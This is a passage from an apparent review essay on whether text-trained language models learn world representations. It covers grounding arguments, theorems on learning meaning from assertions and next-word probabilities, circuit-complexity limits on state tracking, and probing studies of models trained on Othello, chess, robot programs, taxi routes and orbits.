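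There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that models answering questions about capital cities add a particular vector partway through, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the model favoured "Beijing". In 37 percent of cases, adding the vector did nothing.

It is harder to show that a model's success depends on its match with the world, because the statistics of language match the world too. A model's colour vectors might reflect only how people use the words "turquoise" and "navy", which itself reflects the colours. Williams proposes looking for cases where the statistics of language differ from the facts. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher could adjust a model's vectors towards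 the true capitals or towards the most common pairings, and see which change improves its performance more.

What counts as better performance depends on how a model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer but still the most likely next word. Williams argues that a system's task is whatever its training reinforced, so a model trained only to predict text would succeed by saying "Warsaw", while a model also trained on people's ratings of its honesty would fail. The rated model therefore has a task that concerns the world. But the raters only read the answers, so they could give a high rating to instructions for a catapult that would collapse when built.

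Chen and colleagues came closest to running the experiment Williams wants. When they pushed two models' internal activity away from a city's real coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country it was in. But Williams objects that the researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although both models were trained only to predict text, and that they never compared the effect with the effect of disturbing the word statistics.

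The catapult may suit this test better than colours or capitals. Nobody has written about A's device before, so if its parts are arranged unusually, her description will conflict with the general statistics about siege engines. A researcher can then check which of the two the model's vectors match.

### A theorem about code with assertions

The concession about unit tests led to a mathematical result. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a perfect learner could learn from assertions, which are lines of code stating that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions they expect to be true, so the assertions give clues to what the expressions mean.

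The learner in their setting has a better source than any real body of code. It can name two expressions e and e′ and a context κ, meaning the text before and after them, and an oracle tells it whether the two have the same value there. After finitely many questions, the learner has to give every expression e a representation μ(e). It succeeds, or *emulates* the language, if a fixed procedure δ can always tell from the representations and the context whether two expressions have the same value:

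value of e in κ = value of e′ in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true.

This is possible for every language that is *strongly transparent*, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic is such a language. Take these two lines:

```
assert 3+5 == 8
assert 4+4 == 8
```

The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first: the empty string, then 0, 1, 2 and so on. It asks the oracle whether each one has the same value as 3+5. The first match is 8, the tenth string on the list, so the learner represents 3+5 by the number ten. It also represents 4+4 by ten, but 3+6 by eleven. The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the original expression. Since values never change with context, two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same number.

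In this example, the learner can succeed by knowing that 3+5, 4+4 and 8 belong together, even though it has no way to connect 8 with the number of parts in a catapult.

Variables break strong transparency, since x+6 is 8 after x = 2 and 9 after x = 3. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues prove that this can make emulation impossible, using a family of languages with a function leq() that checks whether a number n is less than M. Each program contains n, but M is a fixed property of the language that appears in no program and may be infinite. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that δ can tell, for any n, whether they have the same value. Suppose it queries n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. Those answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001. The two languages disagree at n = 2,000, but the learner has formed the same representations for both, so δ must be wrong in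 one of them. The same problem arises however many queries the learner makes, because M could be finite and just above the largest n it tried.

The paper concludes that assertions do not always provide enough information, which strengthens Bender and Koller's position on code. It proves nothing about natural language, but argues that natural language is probably harder because what a sentence refers to can also depend on the state of the world.

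The theorem still allows some languages with variables to be emulated. A learner that knows M can emulate the language, and according to a footnote, if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The definition of emulation also allows no errors, a standard that people who understand catapults don't meet. The difficulty doesn't seem limited to text, either. If A writes that the rope has held one coconut, then ten, then a thousand, a reader can't tell whether it would hold any number or snap at the next one, but B couldn't settle that with a finite number of trials on a real rope either.

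### Entailment and next-word prediction

Explicit assertions are rare outside code. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) instead uses a clue found in all ordinary writing, which is what people choose to say next. A sentence x *entails* a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "The cup holds two coconuts" entails "The cup holds a coconut".

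Imagine a speaker who picks at random among all the sentences she believes. Once she has said that the cup holds two coconuts, she is exactly as likely to say that it holds a coconut as to repeat herself, because both are true whenever the first sentence was. "The rope is wet" is less likely, because it is true in only some of those situations. So x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. Anyone who knew these probabilities perfectly could read off which sentences entail which, without ever seeing a cup.

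Real people don't talk like this, so the paper also considers speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. If y already follows from x, adding it after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

The proof defines entailment relative to the situations that speakers believe possible. If all of those situations obey the law of the lever, then "the stones drop" entails "the cup rises" for the catapult, and an ideal model's probabilities would contain that entailment. No actual model is ideal, however, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences just by counting sentences would take about 10 billion of them, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. A's instructions surely contain sentences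 longer than ten words, so a model would have to generalize from what it had read, and the researchers doubted that the models of 2022 estimated the probability of rare text well enough.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four large datasets of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, but entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory had predicted they would be less likely. The researchers suggest this is because writers repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples of books, news, reviews and other writing, between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences were entailed by the five before them. The researchers conservatively estimated that the rate would be well under 0.01 percent if speakers avoided redundancy.

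The models' probabilities contain information about entailment, and on the large datasets, models that predicted text better also tended to do better on the test. But the results did not fit the theory of why this should happen, and someone who had only the text and the theory would have interpreted them backwards. The direction also varied by construction, and sentences with "and" and "or" mostly followed the original prediction.

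### Later statements and the argument's scope

In 2021 Bender and three co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together bits of language without reference to meaning. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) writes that she has followed the phrase on social media since then, at first because, as a linguist, she was interested in how a new expression develops. Her recent lecture material still uses the 2020 version of the argument.

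In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) thought it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* contends that Bender and Koller's argument applies to no major model since 2023, even if one accepts its premises. Bender and Koller's own paper gives this some support, since it says the argument does not cover systems trained on reading comprehension tests, which specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. By the same reasoning, the argument does not cover chatbots trained on images or ratings, so the catapult would test it most directly on a model trained only to predict text.

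### Which arguments reach the catapult

Several of the arguments concern only reference. The octopus can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and the model with the unconnected photographs can't count the jumping dogs. One can accept both points and still think that a model has an accurate record of how the catapult's parts are joined. The definition of meaning also leaves this possibility open, because it concerns pairs of expressions and intents and does not address how parts are joined.

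The Java example goes further. Working out what a program does is much like working out what a device does after release, so if code contains no information about how it runs, building instructions may contain none about how the catapult works. The claim that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies would also rule out a usable internal description. But both arguments depend on text containing nothing from which a learner could infer general rules about behaviour, and the concession about unit tests makes that hard to maintain for text that reports results. The theorem about assertions doesn't support that assumption here, because it requires an unknown quantity with no upper limit, and eight parts can be joined in only finitely many ways.

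A reader can also be wrong about what some words refer to and still build something that works. Suppose the octopus consistently swapped the meanings of "left" and "right". If it were able to build on a beach, it would make a mirror image of A's catapult, which would throw the coconut just as far. But if it confused the long end of the catapult's arm with the short end, its catapult would barely throw the coconut.

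## Mathematical limits on tracking many objects

Even if text contains enough information to learn how ropes and levers behave, a model must still be able to do the computation that a description calls for. A transformer with 32 layers recomputes each word's vector 32 times, whether the text describes two events or two thousand. It handles all the words at once within a layer but runs the layers one after another, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of calculations can be if each needs the result of the one before.

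For many questions this doesn't matter. A model can find the total weight of the stones in a net by adding all the weights at once, because their order makes no difference. The difficulty comes when events act on the results of earlier events.

### Five cups and four swaps

Cups 1 to 5 hold a pebble, a shell, a feather, a coin and a bean, in that order. Each move swaps the contents of two cups.

| Swap | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
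|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pebble | shell | feather | coin | bean |
| 1 and 3 | feather | shell | pebble | coin | bean |
| 3 and 5 | feather | shell | bean | coin | pebble |
| 2 and 5 | feather | pebble | bean | coin | shell |
| 1 and 2 | pebble | feather | bean | coin | shell |

The pebble moves in every swap and ends up where it began. But if the swap of cups 3 and 5 comes first and the other three follow in the same order, the pebble ends up in cup 3.

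Someone who does one swap at a time needs a hundred steps for a hundred swaps, but helpers working at the same time can finish in fewer rounds. Of four swaps, one helper works out that the first two together send the contents of cup 1 to cup 5, of cup 5 to cup 3, and of cup 3 to cup 1. The helper can do this without knowing what is in the cups. Meanwhile, another helper works out that the last two swaps send the contents of cup 1 to cup 2, of cup 2 to cup 5, and of cup 5 to cup 1. Combining these results takes one more round. Four swaps therefore take two rounds, eight take three and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds still grows, though slowly, as swaps are added, while a transformer's number of layers stays the same.

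### The classes TC⁰ and NC¹

A standard transformer that has to answer immediately can't correctly track five cups through swap sequences of every length, unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false.

The exact result is about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant for any input length, using gates that can take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the circuit's input. In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of n. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most experts believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody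 has proved it.

Mathematicians write S₅ for the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The task of computing the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements m₁, m₂, …, mₙ is known as the word problem for S₅. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is *complete* for NC¹, meaning that it belongs to NC¹ and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. If constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹.

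In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that their internal numbers have no more than about log n digits for an input of length n. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer can solve the word problem for S₅ in one pass at every input length. The limit comes from computing so much in parallel, which also makes transformers practical to train on huge amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design has similar limits.

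They also note that their result concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might easily solve the same problem when the input is short. The result also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them inside TC⁰.

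Five objects are the threshold because problems with fewer objects reduce to counting. Rearranging three cups is like turning and flipping a triangle. The outcome depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even and on the total number of third-turns, where turns made after an odd number of flips count backwards. Constant-depth circuits can do this kind of counting. Rearrangements of four cups also reduce to counts, but rearrangements of five don't. Mathematicians call groups of rearrangements that reduce in this way *solvable*. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates the result that the word problem is in TC⁰ for every solvable group and complete for NC¹ for every other finite group.

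### Swaps in ordinary descriptions

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give an everyday version of the problem. Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Alice and Carl trade coins, and more trades follow. Keeping track of who has the odd coin is as hard as tracking the cups. Following chess moves is equally hard when the notation gives only the squares where each move starts and ends. But the difficulty depends on how the problem is written, and the researchers note that an existing test of tracking objects in boxes uses a format that is not NC¹-complete.

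A's messages could contain easier and harder changes too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels of difficulty. Applied to the catapult, they might look like this:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | "The pivot is a peg." |
| Replace a value | "Tie the rope to the short end instead." |
| Change a value relative to itself | "Give the frame another quarter turn." |
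| Exchange two values | "Swap the rope and the cup." |

An idealized transformer with about log n digits of precision can handle everything except unrestricted exchanges in texts of any length, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Under some assumptions about rounding, a transformer with fixed precision can only handle values that never change, so it could fail to track even the moving of a rope in a long enough text. Building instructions mostly set and replace values, and rarely call for exchanging two objects.

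### Adding layers

The helpers' method of combining swaps in pairs also works inside a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that for any system with finitely many states and fixed rules, there is a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers that can track n events, where the brackets mean rounding up. That comes to 29 layers for 60 swaps and 77 for 200,000. OLMo 7B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 has 80. Using longer vectors helps much less, because their length would have to grow faster than any power of n.

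They also trained transformers of different sizes on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence each size could track with at least 95 percent accuracy. The number of layers d needed to track n rearrangements was close to 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so tracking twice as many rearrangements took about five more layers. By this formula, a model with six layers can track about 23 rearrangements, and one with 24 layers can track a little over 300. Doubling the length of the vectors in a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

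Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and updates a running record, learned the task with a single layer at every length they tried. Transformers trained on the same sequences needed more layers as the sequences got longer. So this limit comes from the network's design, unlike the one Bender and Koller describe, which comes from a lack of contact with the world. A transformer trained on videos of the cups would face the design limit too.

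### The methods that trained models learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined how small transformers solve the problem once they have learned it. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained models to give the objects' order after each rearrangement. Most of their experiments used a 160-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia.

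Li, Guo and Andreas predicted what probes would find under each possible method. If a model simulated one event per layer, a probe on the tenth layer could read the arrangement after about ten events. If it combined events in pairs, the number of events a probe could cover would double with each layer. The results matched doubling. They also ran models on sequences with a different first rearrangement and pasted in vectors from the original run, starting from the beginning of the sequence. The length they had to paste to restore the original answer also grew exponentially with the depth of the layer. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

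Before combining the swaps, some models used a shortcut, which was to work out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 arrangements, since an even number of swaps, such as the four in the table, can produce only 60 of them. The models then found the right arrangement among the remaining 60 with a version of the pairing method. Even the order of the training examples could determine whether a model learned the shortcut. Models with and without it were almost perfect on sequences up to roughly the length of those in their training. Both types got abruptly worse beyond that length, but models without the shortcut were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

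The pairing method makes it harder to find world states with probes. Partway through the layers, a vector may hold the net effect of the last eight swaps rather than the contents of the cups. A probe for the contents could then fail even though the model goes on to answer correctly. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

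### Writing down the steps

A model can also get around the limit by writing out a chain of thought. If it writes a row listing the contents of all five cups after each swap, it can work out each new row from the previous row and one swap, so the work per row stays the same however many swaps there are.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that

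TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set that transformers can solve if they write t(n) words or symbols before answering. If t(n) grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track any system with finitely many states and fixed rules, including the cups. If t(n) can grow as any power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The proof assumes a slightly modified transformer, such as one in which a word's vector draws on earlier words but not directly on itself.

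Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. But if the number of steps grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, the transformer is still confined to TC⁰. The researchers also trained models to combine a series of rearrangements. Models that wrote out the steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that had to answer at once needed many layers or failed.

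When a model writes out its steps, part of its record of the world is in the text, which makes it harder to tell what the model would have represented without them. For A's purposes it hardly matters where the record is, and most people would also want to take notes to track a hundred swaps.

### Storing parts together or separately

The number of possible situations can be a problem, as well as the number of events. Suppose each of the catapult's eight parts can be sound, worn, cracked or broken, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A reader who is unsure of the catapult's condition could keep one long list with a probability for every combination. Alternatively, she could keep a separate list of four probabilities for each part, which takes only 8 × 4 = 32 entries.

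The separate lists lose nothing if A describes every part exactly, or if the reader's doubts about each part are independent of her doubts about the others. But suppose A writes that the throw fell short, and that only a worn rope or a cracked pivot could explain it. If each fault independently had a 10 percent chance before the message, each now has a chance of about 53 percent. A reader who treats these chances as independent would calculate a 22 percent chance that neither part is faulty, which A's message rules out. If A then checks the rope and finds it sound, the pivot must be cracked, but a reader with separate lists would still put the chance of that at 53 percent.

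Parts can influence each other without causing this problem as long as they are *conditionally independent*, which here means that once the reader has read the text, learning more about one part would tell her nothing about another. The report of the short throw breaks this condition because it connects two parts that were unconnected before. B has to deal with such connections whenever A asks what went wrong.

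Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether small transformers store such information jointly or separately. They ran five random processes in parallel and at each step combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols. The transformers saw only these symbols, with no indication that five processes produced them. If process i needs a list of dᵢ numbers, joint storage takes (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions and separate storage takes (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. The 1s are subtracted because the numbers in each list have a fixed total. For five processes with three numbers each, joint storage takes 242 dimensions and separate storage takes 10.

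After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the vectors, down from about 100 at the start. The transformers stored information about each process in its own set of directions, nearly at right angles to the others. They also learned to store the processes separately when the processes influenced one another in a chain, because the symbols carried enough information about each influence to keep the processes conditionally independent.

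Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some of the symbols with random ones. Because the random symbols could not be told apart from the genuine ones, the uncertainties about the five processes became connected, and storing the processes separately made the model's predictions worse. The transformers still began by using about ten dimensions. With a lot of noise they later used more, but with a little noise they stayed close to separate storage throughout training. Shai and colleagues tested only small models, but they think larger ones may also tend toward separate storage. If so, a language model might represent each part of the catapult well and still be poor at identifying which of two parts caused a short throw.

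A model could also store some parts jointly and the rest separately, which takes between 32 and 65,536 entries. For example, it could store the rope and pivot jointly in 16 entries and the other six parts separately in 24, for a total of 40. A model that stores parts separately can still work out what they do together. To predict whether the arm will rise, it can look up the stones, the coconut, the pivot and the rope at the same time.

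### What the limits allow for a catapult

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can immediately give the right answer for every record of rebuilding the catapult, however long. But A's device has eight parts, and describing it might take twenty sentences. By the formula above, 25 layers would be enough even if every sentence described a swap.

A model can also follow connections through the device. To find out whether the counterweight can move the coconut, it has to trace the links from the counterweight to the arm, the cup, and then the coconut. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives a method in which the model first records which parts touch directly, then which are at most two links apart, then four, then eight. For n parts this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 24 for the catapult. The method needs the connections as a table, with extra blank symbols as working space.

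Predicting whether the arm will rise only requires comparing 40 × 0.5 with 2 × 2, not simulating the throw moment by moment. A chain of hundreds of catapults, each setting off the next, could require a long series of calculations. The commercial models tested on the four levels of change, including Claude Opus 5.5, fell to chance on the two hardest levels only when the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 words or word fragments, far more than A would type on a telegraph.

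These theorems show that suitable transformers exist, but they don't guarantee that training on text will produce one. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tracking tasks with very similar structures and notes that transformers may handle longer sequences on one but not the other, a difference earlier theories can't explain. If a 32-layer model gets the eight-part catapult wrong, the cause is probably something it failed to learn, since the limits of TC⁰ don't rule out a correct answer at that size.

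## Small models trained on worlds that are fully known

It is hard to check what a model has learned from text about the real world, because nobody has a complete record of the situations that such text describes, and few people know everything in a large model's training data. Many researchers therefore train small models on toy worlds, which are artificial domains, such as board games, whose objects and rules are all known. A short program can compute the true state of a board after every move, so researchers can compare it with a model's internal activity, square by square. They also control all the training data, so they can withhold the rules, the board or a quarter of all possible games and be sure that the model didn't get them from another source.

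### Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs in several directions, so whether a move is legal can depend on discs placed long before.

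The model was an eight-layer transformer trained on games written as lists of squares, such as E3 or D6. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that starts empty. The training text did not describe the board, the colours of the discs or which squares were next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players. In unfinished games that neither version had seen, the top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the random-game version, 5.17 percent for the human-game version and 93.29 percent for an untrained copy.

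To rule out memorization, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and retrained the model. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent on games it could not have seen in training.

They next trained probes to read from the model's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 percent, not much better than on an untrained copy of the model. A slightly larger probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong at the best layer, against 26.2 percent for the same probe on the untrained copy. For the version trained on human games, the lowest error rate was 9.4 percent.

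To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe read one chosen disc as the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the N moves that were legal on the altered board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted the moves that were wrongly included or missing. Measured against the altered board, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

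In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board. The model averaged 0.06 errors in these cases, compared with 2.59 without the edit. They are the best evidence against memorization, because the model could not have read any list of moves that leads to such a board.

When the researchers changed a disc at only one layer, though, the next layer could change it back, presumably because the model still had access to the original moves. They had to repeat the edit through all the remaining layers.

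### Mine, yours and empty

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not its colour. This makes sense for a model that always has to predict what the next player can do. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, while a linear probe for colours reached 75 percent.

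This also made edits simpler. To change a square, the researchers added a fixed vector to the model's activity x at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the direction that the probe reads as, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the push. After they changed a disc's owner this way, the model made 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors.

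A researcher could make the same mistake with the catapult. A probe for whether the rope is on the left or right end of the arm might fail on a model that instead records whether the rope and the stones are on the same end. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, especially if the researcher tried only one description of the device.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's internal board doesn't fully explain its moves. If the model always worked out the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move, however, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The researchers suggest that a shortcut may work by then, because few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits to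 the internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model seems to use the board alongside other methods.

Later work found similar board representations in other models. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers have found them even in single-layer models, though they are clearer in deeper ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, BART and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

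### Chess from human games

Random games are unusual training data, because people seldom write down random things. The Othello model trained on human games represented the board less accurately than the one trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) suspected in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that there were too few human games. He trained models on 16 million chess games from a public website, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. The models read the games one character at a time, in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

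The larger model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Each chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in two colours. Linear probes identified the state of 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained copy of the model. Karvonen also checked a sample of 100 of the model's games and found that each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

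Karvonen then found the piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the model's internal board, leaving the written game unchanged. Without this edit, only 40.5 percent of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move it. With the edit, 92 percent were legal. As a side effect, deleting one pawn made the probes read the positions of other pawns less distinctly.

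The models had also learned something about the players' skill. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on the untrained copy. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the larger model won 16.7 percent of them against a chess program at its weakest setting. Adding a vector for high skill to the model's activity raised this to 43.2 percent. One explanation he offers for the lower rate is that the model predicted the moves of poor players because the random opening resembled their play.

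A text-only model could represent the catapult correctly and still give bad advice about it. If A's message reads like the start of a comic story, the most likely continuation may be a reply from an incompetent adviser.

### Robot programs

In training text made from board games, each word is a move. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied text in which the model has to work out what the words do. They used a version of Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid, with five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

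The training text contained 500,000 random programs for a robot, each six to ten commands long. Before each program, the text gave five pairs of grids, written out square by square, that showed the robot's surroundings before and after the program ran. It never included the grids in between. After training, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. It succeeded 92.4 percent of the time.

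As the model wrote, probes predicted from its internal states where the robot would be after the commands so far, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe averaged 63.2 percent across the three, and the largest probe 82.3 percent. But the internal states might have held only a record of the starting grids and the commands, from which a probe calculated the robot's position itself.

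To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and so on. They calculated where the robot would have gone under these rules and trained new probes to read those positions from the same vectors. A probe working from a list of commands should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old. But the linear probe's score fell to 53.1 percent and the largest probe's to 76.1 percent. Swapping only "left" and "right" lowered the largest probe's score by only 1.7 points, but a probe that can read the robot's true path can get the swapped path just by reflecting it.

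Bender and Koller claim that a developer must first equip a learner to interpret unit tests. Nobody told this model that the grids were tests, yet it learned to use them just by predicting the next word. The evidence is limited because every training example had the same layout and five correct pairs of grids, whereas reports of results on the web are scattered and often wrong. Jin and Rinard also changed the meanings of the commands rather than the model's activity, so they did not show that the model uses the robot's position to choose its commands. However, the probes' scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs in the second half of training.

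### Taxi routes and impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. These models would pass most of the tests described so far, including a linear probe for the taxi's location, but the map implied by the routes they generated contained impossible streets.

The researchers used three kinds of training data: the shortest routes between places where real taxi passengers got in and out, the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks through the city. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions.

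Their coherence measure has two parts. For *compression*, they took two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. They sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one route and checked whether it also allowed them after the other, counting a step as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1 percent. A single mismatch counted as a failure. For *distinction*, they took routes that reach different states. One of their scores is

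recall = |B ∩ D| / |B|,

where B is the set of shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not from the second, and D is the set that the model allows after the first route but not after the second. A model with the correct map would score 1 on both parts.

They also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

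| Training routes | Location probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

All three models scored well on the location probes, but the coherence scores were much better at predicting which models could handle detours. Occasional random errors do not explain the impossible streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes stayed much closer to the real one.

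The compression score is strict, and it depends on the threshold for counting a step as allowed. When Vafa and colleagues lowered that threshold from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the random-walk model's score rose to 0.79, while its recall stayed at 0.97. The two models trained on shortest routes still scored poorly, at 0.36 and 0.29. The conclusion that these two lack a coherent map therefore looks safer than the conclusion about the random-walk model.

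The same measures, applied to Othello, largely confirmed the earlier findings. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for recall, and it completed 97 percent of games legally with detours at a tenth of its moves. The model trained on human tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and it completed 5 percent of games legally with the same rate of detours.

Random data seems to help because it exposes a model to many unusual situations where habits learned from sensible play fail. Writing about machines is more like the tournament games, because people mostly describe devices that make sense. A model may therefore learn what usually goes with a throwing arm without learning what would happen if the arm were mounted backwards. Karvonen's chess results suggest that enough human data can partly make up for this, but he did not run the coherence tests.

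### A board made of many small rules

A model could also compute the board correctly without learning a single general rule for flipping discs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, argues that the random-game model computes the board with many separate rules, each limited to a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that if the last move was A4, B4 held an opponent's disc, and C4 held the player's, then the disc at B4 flips. Similar rules would cover other squares and directions. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains one general method, but their best guess was that it does not.

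A person who knows Othello needs only one rule for all 64 squares, so the finding makes the model look less impressive. But a commenter on the report thought such a collection of rules might be close to the best that a network of this design can do. The edits to impossible boards also show that the rules combine correctly in situations absent from training. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still treats the network as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules, and points out that no simple feature of the last move determines which moves are legal.

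How much this matters depends on how well the rules cover new cases. An Othello board has the same squares in every game, so a model can learn a separate set of rules for each one. The catapult has no fixed squares, so a rule about a rope at the end of a pole is useful only if it applies to ropes and poles in general, including ones that A joins in a way nobody has described before.

### Orbits without Newton's law

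Othello, chess and street maps have a finite number of states, but planets can be anywhere. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training example listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The model's predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions.

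Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

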